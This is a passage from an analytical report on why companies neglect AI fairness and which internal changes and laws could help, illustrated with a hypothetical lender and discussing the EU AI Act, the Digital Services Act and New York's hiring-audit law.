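| Lost a lawsuit | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Did not | 3 of 20 (15%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| All | 51 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

Within each kind of company, people are equally likely to test for bias whatever their leaders think. But combining the companies gives an odds ratio of (51/49) ÷ (24/76), or about 3.3, well within the range that Smith and colleagues found. Their adjustments for industry and size would not remove this effect unless lawsuits also varied with industry and size.

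Cause and effect could also run the other way, if employees who test for bias persuade their leaders to take it seriously. Since the same person answered both sets of questions, someone with a high opinion of her employer might give generous answers to both. Only 49% of respondents described themselves as product managers. The others included product marketers and designers, who may know less about what their company tests.

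It is still plausible that leaders matter. One interviewee said that when leaders make their expectations clear, everyone else feels free to raise concerns. Ali and colleagues' interviewees described the reverse, saying no executive was willing to let an ethics team get in the way of a launch. The interviews suggest how leadership could have an effect, and the survey results are consistent with one. Neither shows how large any effect is, or whether the reported practices made any product fairer.

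### How widespread the pattern is

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. People in both early and recent studies complain of too few staff, too little time, and managers who resist precautions that would cost money or delay a launch. Responsible AI work is even harder for start-ups than for large companies, because start-ups are trying to survive and rarely have a team dedicated to it.

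Most of these studies concern the United States or Europe, but practitioners interviewed elsewhere have made similar complaints. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 software practitioners with projects across 23 countries and found that fairness often ranked below model performance, deadlines and missing features.

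Over the same period, companies have done more fairness work. In studies published before about 2022, many participants had never tested a model for fairness or heard of the available tools. Since 2023, more of them have described regular tests, specialist jobs and mandatory checklists. At some companies, good documentation of how a model performs now counts towards employees' performance targets, an exception to the complaint that performance reviews ignore such work. Deng and colleagues also describe a study by Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought that AI ethics had become more important.

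Fairness work can grow rapidly and still be a low priority. Most interviewees judge their own resources against those of product teams. If a company doubles its fairness staff from 5 to 10 while its product staff grows from 500 to 1,000, the fairness staff make up the same share of the company as before and may feel just as neglected. More roles and policies also don't guarantee better outcomes for users, because companies can adopt them without changing their everyday practice, which is known as decoupling. Some practitioners told researchers that their own reviews risked becoming box-ticking exercises.

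### What persuades managers

Deng and colleagues identify four arguments or conditions that practitioners think could win more support from their managers:

- Tools and procedures that make the work easier.
- Long-term profit and the company's reputation.
- Demand from customers and users.
- Existing regulation, or regulation that the company expects.

These arguments mostly appeal to the company's interests, which suggests that practitioners don't expect moral arguments to be enough. Practitioners separate customer demand from long-term profit because a customer who asks for an explanation of a model's decisions offers an immediate reward for providing one. Several studies warn that arguments based on profit can lead a company to adopt only the practices that improve its image.

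Some of these motives would do little to help the people at greatest risk. The lender's refused applicants aren't its customers, so customer demand might never include them, and the press is unlikely to report that someone has a thin credit file two years after a refusal. Easier tools still wouldn't show which refused applicants would have repaid. Regulation could require the lender to look for these harms even when it had no commercial reason to.

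The list describes what practitioners have tried or recommend. It isn't based on experiments that compared the four, so it doesn't show which works best.

### Evidence that metrics are not the whole explanation

More than 120 of the 161 studies also report that practitioners lack the knowledge or training to do this work well, about as many as report that the work has low priority. Some engineers can't explain the difference between common fairness measures. Others have tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data, although a model can often infer it from other information. In one study that Deng and colleagues describe, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to justify the model with the ones they picked.

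A company could therefore abolish its quarterly targets and still launch unfair models. This fits the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, in which most engineers didn't follow a technical guide to correcting bias. But ignorance is hard to separate from low priority, because engineers may lack training in fairness when their company doesn't care enough to pay for it.

Most of the recommender engineers considered fairness an important part of their work, and one called it "tiring but really rewarding". Ali and colleagues' interviewees met some product teams that were defensive and dismissive, but many more that were sympathetic. These findings fit the multitask model, in which an engineer can care about fairness and still spend nearly all her effort on something else. They are harder to reconcile with the view that companies neglect fairness because their employees are indifferent.

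The work also goes well at some companies. Smith and colleagues cite a 2022 study of German start-ups by Sloane and Zakrzewski, who found that ethical practices succeeded where staff treated them as both an individual and a shared responsibility. The study shows that a small company under commercial pressure can sometimes put ethics into practice, but the same approach might not work outside Germany, which has a tradition of giving workers a say in company decisions.

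### How far to trust the interviews

The agreement among more than 120 studies is less impressive than it sounds, because a study can report a problem that most of its participants don't have. The interview studies in the review had 27 participants on average. If only 10% of practitioners had seen their company neglect responsible AI, and each of them mentioned it, the chance of hearing about it at least once in 27 interviews would be

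$$1 - 0.9^{27} \approx 94\%.$$

Researchers normally look for themes that several people raise. But even if they required three people to mention the problem, about half of such studies would still report it. The count is good evidence that neglect occurs in many places, but it doesn't show what share of companies or launches it affects.

The way researchers frame their questions can also influence the answers. Ali and colleagues told participants that they were interested in organisational barriers and challenges, which invites complaints. Yan and colleagues took more care and asked engineers to describe a recent project before raising the subject of fairness. Few people outside this field would volunteer for an hour-long interview about fairness, so most samples probably overrepresent people who care about it. The studies aren't fully independent either, because researchers often recruit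 through the same professional networks and read one another's work.

The evidence is also geographically narrow. Of Rakova and colleagues' 26 interviewees, 21 were in the United States. Deng and colleagues give the share of studies with American participants as about 80% in one passage and 38% in another, so the figure is uncertain. Only 9 of the 161 studies included anyone from Asia. Most of the studies also concern older kinds of machine learning, and few examine work inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Work practices at those companies may have changed a great deal since the latest study appeared in August 2025.

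Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported. An interviewee can describe how it feels to argue with a product manager, but may not know why an executive turned down a request. The records and testimony in the Meta case were more useful for learning executives' reasons. Only three of the 161 studies used contextual inquiry, which combines observing people at work with asking them questions, and only two used controlled experiments. Very few followed the same people over time, so most of the evidence of progress comes from comparing different samples in different years. Some researchers have ties to the industry. Google funded Smith and colleagues' study and employed one of Ali's co-authors, and several of the review's authors work at Microsoft. The findings are often unflattering to technology companies, so there is no obvious sign that these ties softened them.

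The most important gap is that researchers seldom ask about feedback loops or rare harms separately. Neither is among the main themes of Deng and colleagues' review. Interviewees usually talk about "fairness" or "ethics" as a whole, which could mean anything from a large difference in acceptance rates that a team could measure in an afternoon to an error that affects 1 user in 10,000. Managers who ignore the difference in acceptance rates probably do so because of their priorities, but they may miss the rare error because they have no way to see it.

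Researchers could learn more by asking about particular launches. For each product team's last ten launches, they could record every warning raised, what evidence managers asked for, which metric they expected to fall and what they decided. A year later, the researchers could check which warnings had proved correct. This would show how often managers put metrics ahead of a correct warning, and how often the warnings were wrong.

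## Changes inside the company: goals, reviews, authority and pay

A company can act on many of these problems without waiting for a regulator. It can set targets for fairness, judge launches over a longer period, search for rare harms, review products before release, let reviewers stop a launch, and change what it pays people for. Hardly anyone has tested whether these changes reduce harm to users, so the case for each depends mainly on which cause of neglect it removes and how easily people can get around it.

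### Fairness as a goal or a limit

The engineer in the multitask example put 0.67 units of effort into product work and 0.07 into fairness work when she received a bonus of 0.7 per unit for product work and none for fairness. If the company could measure fairness work too and also paid her 0.3 per unit for it, she would put 0.47 into each.

Some practitioners want this kind of change. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews and workshops with 48 people at 12 technology companies. One participant found it hard to justify fairness work because it didn't move "any of the top-line metrics". Another wanted to show a vice-president a quarterly list that rated each product manager green, yellow or red on fairness.

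For many products, a guardrail would suit the purpose better than a goal. The hypothetical lender doesn't need its engineers to narrow the gap between groups at any price, but it does need to notice when a launch widens it. A launch rule could have these parts:

- **Limit.** A new model may not widen the gap in acceptance rates between groups X and Y by more than 3 percentage points, and the A/B test must rule out a larger increase with 95% confidence.
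- **Minimum sample.** The test continues until each version has at least 4,100 applicants from group Y.
- **Follow-up.** After 12 months, a named employee compares the credit scores of applicants on whom the old and new models disagreed. The company reserves the money for this before launch.

The minimum sample gives the test an 80% chance of clearing a model that leaves the gap unchanged. The old model approves 70% of group X and 55% of group Y, and group X is four times as large, so the number of group Y applicants per version is

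$$n_Y = \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2\left[\,2(0.55)(0.45) + \tfrac{2}{4}(0.70)(0.30)\right]}{0.03^2} \approx 4{,}100.$$

That means about 20,600 applicants per version in total, less than half of the lender's usual 50,000.

The lender's new model would fail badly because it doubles the gap from 15 points to 30. Suppose the team revises it, and the next version approves 72% of group X and 54.5% of group Y. The measured gap grows by 2.5 points, but with 50,000 applicants per version the true increase could be as much as 3.8 points, so this version fails too. The team could collect more than six times as much data or improve the model. A version that approves 71% of group X and 55% of group Y would pass.

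Even that version might refuse 3% of group Y whom the old model would approve, while approving another 3% whom the old model would refuse. Each version of the test would include about 300 people whom only the old model would approve. Because people are assigned at random, one set of 300 would get loans from the old model and the other would get refusals from the new one. The lender needs about 250 per version to detect a 20-point difference in credit scores, so the follow-up would work if at least five-sixths of them let the lender check their records. The lender should also follow the people whom only the new model would approve, because some of them will default. It will probably have replaced the model by the time the follow-up ends, so it would mainly use the result to tighten or relax the limit for later launches.

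Somebody still has to choose the 3 points. Saint-Jacques and colleagues at LinkedIn faced a similar problem with their inequality index, and they describe a way to find out how much a manager values equality. They ask her to imagine a website with 1 million sessions a week, 95% of which come from half of the users. The company could reduce that share to 70% but would lose some sessions, and they ask for the lowest total she would accept. Under the square-root version of the Atkinson index, the answer is about 749,000. A manager who refuses to go below 900,000 cares less about equality than that version implies, and the company can adjust the index to match. It helps to ask her in advance, when she doesn't yet know which launch her answer will block.

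### Gaming, and harms that resist measurement

One of Madaio and colleagues' participants warned that a numerical requirement "becomes easy to game, without making things more fair." The lender's rule could be gamed in this way. The new model approves 880 of 2,000 applicants in group Y, or 44%. Suppose the team adds a page that estimates people's chances before they apply, and the page deters 500 people in group Y whom the model would have refused. The group's acceptance rate rises to 59% and the gap shrinks to about 15 points, although the lender has made no extra loans. The team could also close the gap by refusing more people in group X.

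The lender can block these tricks by tracking applications and loans in each group as well as acceptance rates, though the team may then find new ones. People can manipulate profit figures too, and companies have accountants check those figures rather than stop measuring profit. Similarly, someone outside the product team could define the groups, calculate the gap and look for odd changes in who applies.

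The objection that some harms can't easily be measured is harder to answer. If the company pays engineers to narrow the gap in acceptance rates, the multitask model predicts that they will spend less time on fairness problems the gap doesn't measure, such as the bankruptcy error. The company could tie pay only to the harms it can measure and have separate staff on flat salaries look for the rest. This would work only if product teams acted on what those staff found.

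There is little evidence on how fairness targets perform in practice. Deng and colleagues found documentation targets at some companies, but these don't show how fairness targets would perform, because a well-documented model can still be unfair.

### Judging launches over a longer period

A company can detect slower harms by keeping a long-term control group, a small random share of users who stay on the old version after everyone else moves to the new one. If the lender has 2 million applicants a year and keeps 1% of them on its old model, the control group will contain about 4,000 people from group Y, enough to detect a change of roughly two points in the gap. If the new model earns an extra $50,000 per 10,000 applicants, the control group costs about $100,000 a year in lost profit.

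Large companies already run long experiments for commercial reasons. Sigerson and colleagues found that at least seven platforms had tested a single feature for three months or more. In one of these tests, Facebook stopped sending users less relevant notifications. These users spent less time on the site at first, but after a year they spent more than the control group. A company that can run a year-long test of notifications could presumably also track refused applicants for a year. However, most research on long-term effects covers a shorter period. *Many Hands Make Light Work*, for example, uses "long-term" to mean many weeks, which is too short to show the effects of a thin credit file.

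A control group won't reveal harm caused by training data that both versions share. A company also can't ethically leave people on a version it knows has a serious fault.

Monitoring fairness after release is cheaper, yet many teams don't do it. Participants in Madaio and colleagues' study typically tracked adoption, revenue and speed after launch but not fairness, even when they had assessed fairness beforehand. Monitoring was harder for consultants, who might lose track of a system after handing it to a client.

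Without monitoring, the lender's launch rule could fail even if everyone obeyed it. Under the rule, the lender compares each new model only with the one before. If it launches four models a year and each widens the gap by 2 points, every launch could stay within the limit while the gap grows from 15 points to 23 in one year and 31 in two. That is a wider gap than the one produced by the model the rule was meant to stop. The lender therefore also needs to compare the gap, on a schedule, with a fixed baseline, such as the gap in the year it adopted the rule.

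A company could enforce the schedule by making a model's approval to run expire after 12 months unless someone had re-evaluated it. The product team would then have to show that the model was still acceptable, which would shift the burden of proof that ethics workers complain about. The risk is that managers would extend every approval automatically. It would help to make a particular person responsible for ensuring that re-evaluations happen. One of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees proposed an operations role to make sure that assessments continue after deployment.

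### Looking for rare harms

The lender has to look directly for errors that affect 1 applicant in 10,000, because neither a launch rule nor a control group will reliably reveal them. Complaints are a natural place to start.

With 2 million applicants a year, the bankruptcy error would affect about 200 people under the old system and 400 under the new one. If one in twenty of them complains, complaints would rise from 10 to 20, which nobody is likely to notice among thousands of others. However, a single complaint can be enough to expose the error. If an investigator traces it to the bankruptcy of a stranger with the same surname, the lender can search all its past decisions for the same kind of mismatch and find affected people who never complained.

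Companies increasingly collect reports of incidents from users. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who build internal databases of these reports, and others who work with customer service staff to include them in audits. These databases still omit people who never learn that an error affected them.

Adversarial testing doesn't depend on complaints. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) recommends it for finding failures that are very unlikely but severe. The paper combines it with failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method in which a team lists the ways a product could fail, rates each by likelihood and severity, and deals with the worst first. The lender's testers might try applicants with common surnames, twins who share an address, or people who recently changed their names.

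Raji and colleagues suggest judging a failure's likelihood partly by how often it occurs during adversarial tests. But testers choose cases that they expect to cause trouble, so the results are weak evidence of how often the failure will harm real applicants. A team that wants to launch could also rate a serious harm as unlikely only because nobody has seen it yet.

Testers also have to consider combinations of characteristics. The *AI Fairness Checklist* by Madaio, Stark and colleagues warns that considering each group separately can hide harm to people who belong to more than one. Suppose a lender approves 70% of white women and Black men but only 50% of white men and Black women. If the four groups are the same size, men, women, Black applicants and white applicants all have an approval rate of 60%.

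Some companies invite outsiders to look for bias in their software. Security teams have long paid "bug bounties" to hackers who report vulnerabilities. In 2021 Twitter ran a similar contest for bias in the software it used to crop images. The winner, who received $3,500, showed that the software favoured faces that looked slim, young and light-skinned. The contest was a cheap way to get ideas that Twitter's own staff might not have had. It worked partly because Twitter could publish the software, whereas a lender can't give strangers its applicants' credit records. Outsiders may also concentrate on faults that are easy to demonstrate rather than those that do the most damage.

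Deng and colleagues report that companies recruiting ordinary users as testers struggle to find people from marginalised groups, partly because of restrictions on collecting demographic data. They also report that managers are reluctant to show unfinished features to outsiders.

### Checklists

Teams may neglect unfairness for the more basic reason that it is nobody's job to look for it. A review before release addresses this. Madaio and colleagues' participants said that teams often discovered problems by chance, for example because two employees happened to sit near each other. One said that without a fixed point at which to object, a person could raise a concern only by being an "annoying squeaky wheel".

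The researchers and participants designed a checklist that covers a product's life from the first idea to changes after launch. It has no pass mark. A team has to start by considering which groups the product might harm, what kinds of harm are possible and how these compare with the benefits. The aim is to start discussions that might not otherwise happen and to make raising concerns a normal part of the process.

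Checklists have had mixed results in other fields. After hospitals introduced surgical checklists, nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns and surgeons were more likely to listen. In aviation, pilots skipped or combined items they thought other checks made redundant, and misuse of checklists contributed to several crashes in the 1980s. Researchers found that how an airline worked mattered as much as what was on the checklist.

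Fairness checklists are harder to evaluate than surgical ones because a surgical team can usually tell within days whether the patient has an infection, while a product team may never learn whether its discussion protected anyone. Madaio and colleagues had not yet tried their checklist with working teams when they published it, so their paper is good evidence of what practitioners want but doesn't show what the checklist achieves. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, examines another problem, which is that a general list can be too vague for a particular product. The lender would probably have to add its own items on thin credit files and record matching.

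Because the checklist has no pass mark, it is harder to game but also easier to ignore. A team could discuss the 30-point gap thoroughly and still launch the model. For harms that the lender can count, using the checklist and the launch rule together would be better.

### Internal audits

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, propose a much more thorough review by a separate team of employees. At the lender, its five stages might go like this:

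| Stage | What the auditors would do |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Identify who could be affected, including refused applicants, and how badly |
| Mapping | Find out who built each part of the system, and interview them |
| Artifact collection | Gather records of the data, the model and earlier decisions, and note what is missing |
| Testing | Compare groups and try cases that could cause serious errors |
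| Reflection | Weigh the results against the company's principles and agree on repairs, a delay or cancellation |

The first stage includes a social impact assessment, which considers how the product might change people's lives as well as how accurate it is. Some laws now require such assessments. The auditors also keep a file that explains the main decisions, an idea from the medical device industry. This file would be valuable at a company that reorganises often, because a new team could see why the previous one accepted a risk.

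Internal auditors can examine training data and unfinished models before anybody gets hurt, which outsiders usually can't do. But they work for the company they are auditing, and Raji and colleagues warn that an audit could become a way to manage the company's reputation. They illustrate their method with two invented products, a camera that detects smiles and a tool that screens families for child abuse, so the paper doesn't show how often real audits change a launch.

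Audits are also slow, and Raji and colleagues say that they have to be. One of Madaio and colleagues' participants worked in a market where "competitors are on a weekly cadence". According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year. If a tenth of these led to launches and each audit took 20 working days, such a company would need about 90 full-time auditors. It will have to choose what to audit, and Raji and colleagues don't say how. The lender could audit every new credit model and only a random sample of smaller changes. Random sampling would give product teams some reason to be careful even when they don't expect an audit.

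Lenders may already require fairness testing. Deng and colleagues found that companies in fields with anti-discrimination laws, such as finance and recruitment, often made it a formal requirement without assigning anyone with the expertise to do it.

Reviews can also mislead people outside the company. Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova, in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, interviewed 19 people who work on AI in law, regulation and civil society. The interviewees thought the documents that companies publish about their models were useful, but worried that companies would document their most admirable systems instead of their riskiest. They also worried that companies would treat users' interests as secondary, rely too much on transparency to bring about change, and use the documents to pass responsibility for safe use to the public. The study reports these perceptions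 but doesn't measure how often the problems occur. A company could address the concern about selective publication by letting someone else choose which reviews to publish, or by publishing how many reviews it completed and how many led to a change.

### The power to stop a launch

A review has little effect if the product manager can ignore it. Rakova and colleagues raised this problem in a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups concluded that people at many levels should be able to veto a system, from individual employees to oversight committees, investors and board members. They wanted the veto to be final, whatever the other considerations. They also wanted the company to ask whether it should use AI for the task at all before discussing how to make the system fair.

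The workshop attracted people who were already interested in responsible AI, and nobody tested the idea. Some indirect evidence supports it. A participant in Madaio and colleagues' study recalled that teams used to ship products with accessibility problems but now "definitely block shipping" because of them. A clear list of requirements let one person ask for a review without having to win an argument. Engineers also respected a clear "no" from their legal teams. However, accessibility reviewers can check whether software works with a screen reader, while fairness reviewers often have to judge a harm that hasn't happened yet.

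Reviewers will make mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 200 proposed launches would do serious harm. A good reviewer stops 8 of them, but also stops 19 of the 190 harmless ones. She has prevented most of the serious harm, yet 19 of her 27 vetoes were wrong. Product teams will remember those 19, and because the 8 harmful launches never took place, she may be unable to prove she was right about them. If those teams influence her performance review, she will soon learn to approve nearly everything.

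This is a reason to protect the reviewer, but also to doubt that every veto should be final. A sensible compromise would let a product team challenge the facts but not argue that the profit is worth the harm. If the reviewer says that the new model refuses too many creditworthy people in group Y, the team could bring better evidence about repayment to an independent panel, and the launch would wait for the panel's decision. If the reviewer was wrong, the delay would also hurt people who applied during it, so the panel should have a deadline.

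Employees without a veto also need protection when they object. One participant in Madaio and colleagues' study asked how a company could give everyone a "big red button" without labelling whoever pressed it a troublemaker. The participant had also heard senior staff tell a room full of junior designers to act ethically and not worry about their careers, which is much easier for senior staff to do. Confidential reporting is less helpful in a small team, where everyone can guess who objected. Some of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed therefore recommend a route to someone outside the company when internal channels fail, but how to support such a route remains an open question.

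### Promotion and pay

Companies could begin by rewarding fairness work that employees already do. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) reports how 23 practitioners at 17 companies said they worked with colleagues in other jobs. Most of the organisations in the study left fairness work out of annual evaluations. One machine-learning engineer had written a course on fairness in her spare time, and her company adopted it as standard training for new employees. As a woman of colour, she was uncomfortable about lecturing everyone on why fairness mattered.

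Counting such work towards promotion would be easy and would correct an obvious injustice, but it might also lead employees to create many courses just to get promoted. Ideally, a company would reward people for harm they prevented, but prevented harm is hard to observe when a team heeds a warning and changes the product. If an engineer predicts that a model will widen the gap between groups and an A/B test confirms it, the company has evidence that she was right before the model reaches everyone.

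Executive pay matters because executives choose the metrics that everyone else has to meet. But tying a small part of a bonus to fairness may look good in an annual report and change nothing. Suppose an executive can earn a bonus of $1 million. Of that, $900,000 depends on revenue growth, at $90,000 for each percentage point up to ten, and $100,000 depends on meeting a fairness target. If meeting the target would reduce growth by two points, she would lose $180,000 to earn $100,000. The fairness part would have to be about 17% of the bonus for her to break even.

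The company could instead withhold the executive's entire bonus unless the fairness target is met. That would give her a strong incentive to meet the target, but also to choose an easy one or a definition of fairness that makes the results look good. The board would need figures from someone who doesn't report to her.

Microsoft set a precedent for tying pay to preventing harm in 2024, when it announced after serious breaches that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on progress in security. Security is an easier case than fairness, though, because a company can lose customers after a breach, while a lender loses no existing customers when the applicants it refused go elsewhere.

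Shareholders can ask for such changes but often can't impose them. At Meta's annual meeting in May 2025, shareholders voted on a proposal that the company adopt child-safety targets and publish figures showing whether harm had fallen. It did not pass. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so no proposal can pass without his support. The result is therefore weak evidence of what other shareholders wanted.

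### The business case and borrowed budgets

Many practitioners avoid these arguments about authority by telling managers that fairness is profitable. This approach suits managers who neglect fairness out of ignorance, and sometimes the claim is true, as it would have been at the British lender whose examiners turned away profitable applicants.

But a business case justifies spending only up to what the company would gain. The hypothetical lender would reject a $100,000 repair that recovered its $54,000 in lost profit, even if the repair also spared refused applicants their $180,000 in extra costs. Deng and colleagues cite research on companies that adopted ethical practices only where those practices served the companies' commercial interests. An employee who has spent years arguing that fairness is profitable will also be in a weak position to argue for a repair that would lose money.

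Another tactic is to attach fairness to work that already has money and authority. One data scientist in the 2023 interviews had developed a checklist for racial bias, but the company repeatedly refused to adopt it. Every product team already had to complete a ten-question privacy assessment before launch, so the data scientist's team allied with the privacy team and added some fairness questions to the assessment. They didn't have to persuade anyone to fill in a new form, and people from other teams began asking how they could help.

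A product manager in the same study instead drew on engineering culture, scoring models from 1 to 10 on whether they included any fairness analysis or explanation of their results. "Engineers, they just don't like low scores," the manager said. Other participants used numbers in a similar way but felt that the numbers left out much of what fairness meant.

Deng and colleagues call this "piggybacking", and the people who did it were uneasy. The data scientist doubted that the arrangement would last and wanted senior managers to fund fairness work directly. Privacy and fairness goals can also conflict. A privacy reviewer usually wants the company to hold less personal information, but the lender can't calculate the gap between groups unless it knows, or can estimate, who belongs to each. If the privacy form includes only a few questions about fairness, the privacy reviewer will probably prevail.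 The form may have no questions about harms unrelated to privacy, such as a feedback loop that takes two years to develop.

Piggybacking is still a reasonable way to start, because the realistic alternative in this case was no fairness review. An imperfect question that every team must answer is probably more useful than a thorough checklist that management has rejected.

### Cuts and automation

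Most of these remedies depend on people the company can dismiss. Deng and colleagues found that design, user research and policy jobs in responsible AI were often insecure. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people, several of whom had left their organisations within about a year, though the paper doesn't give their reasons.

The best-known cuts to AI ethics teams followed a change of owner or strategy. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company cut the team that had run its bias contest the year before. In March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles, while it was rapidly adding AI to its products. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules. Cuts like this can leave a company with all its policies but without the people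 who know how to apply them to a particular product.

NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of risks to privacy and society. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new or complex issues. Automation could be an improvement if reviewers had been spending their time on trivial changes, and software could apply the lender's 3-point limit more consistently than a tired employee. But it is hard to decide which changes are low risk. A change to record matching might look routine on a questionnaire because the engineers who fill it in don't know about the bankruptcy error.

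These cases are a poor guide to the overall trend, because news outlets report layoffs but seldom cover the growth in fairness jobs since 2023. The cuts do show that a company can reverse years of work within days. To detect a harm that takes two years to appear, someone must still be monitoring for it then.

The lender could add two safeguards that would survive an ordinary reorganisation, although a determined chief executive could still get around them. It could program its launch software to reject any model without results for each group, so that a manager who wanted to skip the comparison would have to switch off the check and leave a record. It could also pay an outside research group in advance for the 12-month follow-up, under a contract that allows the group to publish the results.

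## Laws, liability and other outside pressure

A determined chief executive can get around almost any internal safeguard, but she can't repeal a law. A law's effect on the company's decisions depends on the size of the penalty, the chance of getting caught and how long the case takes.

### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose that a product does $100 million of harm to people outside the company. There is a 10% chance that a court penalises the company, the penalty comes five years later, and the company discounts future costs at 15% a year. For the company to take the harm fully into account, the penalty F has to satisfy

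$$\frac{0.10 \times F}{1.15^5} = \$100\ \text{million},$$

which gives about $2 billion. A penalty of $100 million, which seems to match the harm, would count for only about $5 million in today's decision. The company would then refuse to spend $6 million on a repair that prevented all of the harm.

Better detection and faster cases reduce the penalty needed. If the chance of a penalty were 50% and it came after one year, $230 million would be enough. Companies do sometimes pay billions, as in Meta's child-safety settlement of up to $17.1 billion (Deese, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*). But Shavell observed that a larger penalty makes no difference to a company that couldn't pay it.

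The calculation also assumes that whoever gains from the launch will still be at the company to bear the loss. A manager might earn a $200,000 bonus for the launch and leave after two years, three years before the penalty. She could still lose money if she kept her shares, or if investors already expected the penalty when she sold them. The company could also require her to repay the bonus. But with a 10% chance of a penalty in five years, the expected repayment is equivalent to only about $10,000 today, or 5% of the bonus.

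A small penalty for skipping a check might influence her more. If she skipped a fairness assessment and had a 50% chance of being caught by an inspector after one year and losing $40,000, she would weigh that threat like a loss of about $17,000 today. This supports laws that require companies to look for harm as well as laws that punish it, though she could meet the requirement with a poor assessment.

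### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on requiring companies to look for harm. The strictest requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including software that judges people's creditworthiness or screens job applicants. Under Article 9, the company that provides such a system must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep this analysis up to date while the system is in use. The company must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it chose beforehand.

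Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, its developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs, or reduce that risk as far as possible. Policing software that updates itself from patrol records fits this description well. The hypothetical lender is a less clear case because it replaces its model every few months, so it could argue that no single model continues to learn. The clause also concerns bias that returns to the system as data, so it may not cover a refused applicant who gives up and never applies for credit again.

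Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. Serious incidents can include deaths, injuries and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so illegal discrimination could qualify. A company is unlikely to notice such discrimination if it never compares how its system treats different groups, so the monitoring duty matters more for unfair treatment than the reporting duty.

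Most of this doesn't yet bind the lender. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, a few days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence* and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* give the following dates:

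| Part of the AI Act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | In effect since February 2025 |
| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | In effect since August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | Generally in effect since August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring and hiring | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products | Postponed to August 2, 2028 |

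The postponed rules include Articles 9 and 15. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone as a whole. But these two articles apply to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were also postponed. Articles 72 and 73 therefore probably have little practical effect on lenders or employers before December 2027. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, by contrast, already have to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents.

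The amendment also gives companies more room to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Engineers who told researchers they couldn't check for unfairness without such data would have less of an excuse for not checking.

A large company that breaches the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This limit does not depend on the amount of harm, so a lender with a turnover of €400 million could be fined at most €15 million for a breach that did €100 million of harm. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, that fine would count for about €750,000.

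### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act already puts some pressure on online platforms' use of engagement metrics. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks from its design and algorithms every year, and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They include risks to children, to mental wellbeing and to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. The platform must then reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion for Meta.

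The European Commission, which enforces these rules, used them in 2024 against TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos and liking posts. TikTok had launched the rewards programme in France and Spain without first submitting a risk assessment. The Commission opened a case in April and threatened to suspend the programme. By August, TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the whole EU. Losing a feature within four months gives a product team a much stronger reason to do the assessment next time than expecting a fine in five years.

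The Commission's broader case, on TikTok's main app, has moved more slowly. The Commission opened it in February 2024 and two years later reached a preliminary finding that the app's addictive design broke the law. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommendation system, which all tend to increase the time people spend in an app. TikTok rejected the finding. These cases show that a regulator can treat engagement-driven design itself as the problem, but they concern compulsive use and the protection of children, not differences between groups. The platform also writes its own risk assessment, so it can describe a gap between groups in vague terms if it has never measured one.

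### New York's hiring audits

New York City has tried a lighter approach, requiring employers to publish figures and relying on public attention to put pressure on them. Its Local Law 144 covers software that helps choose people for jobs or promotions. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has been audited for bias within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received the required notices. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

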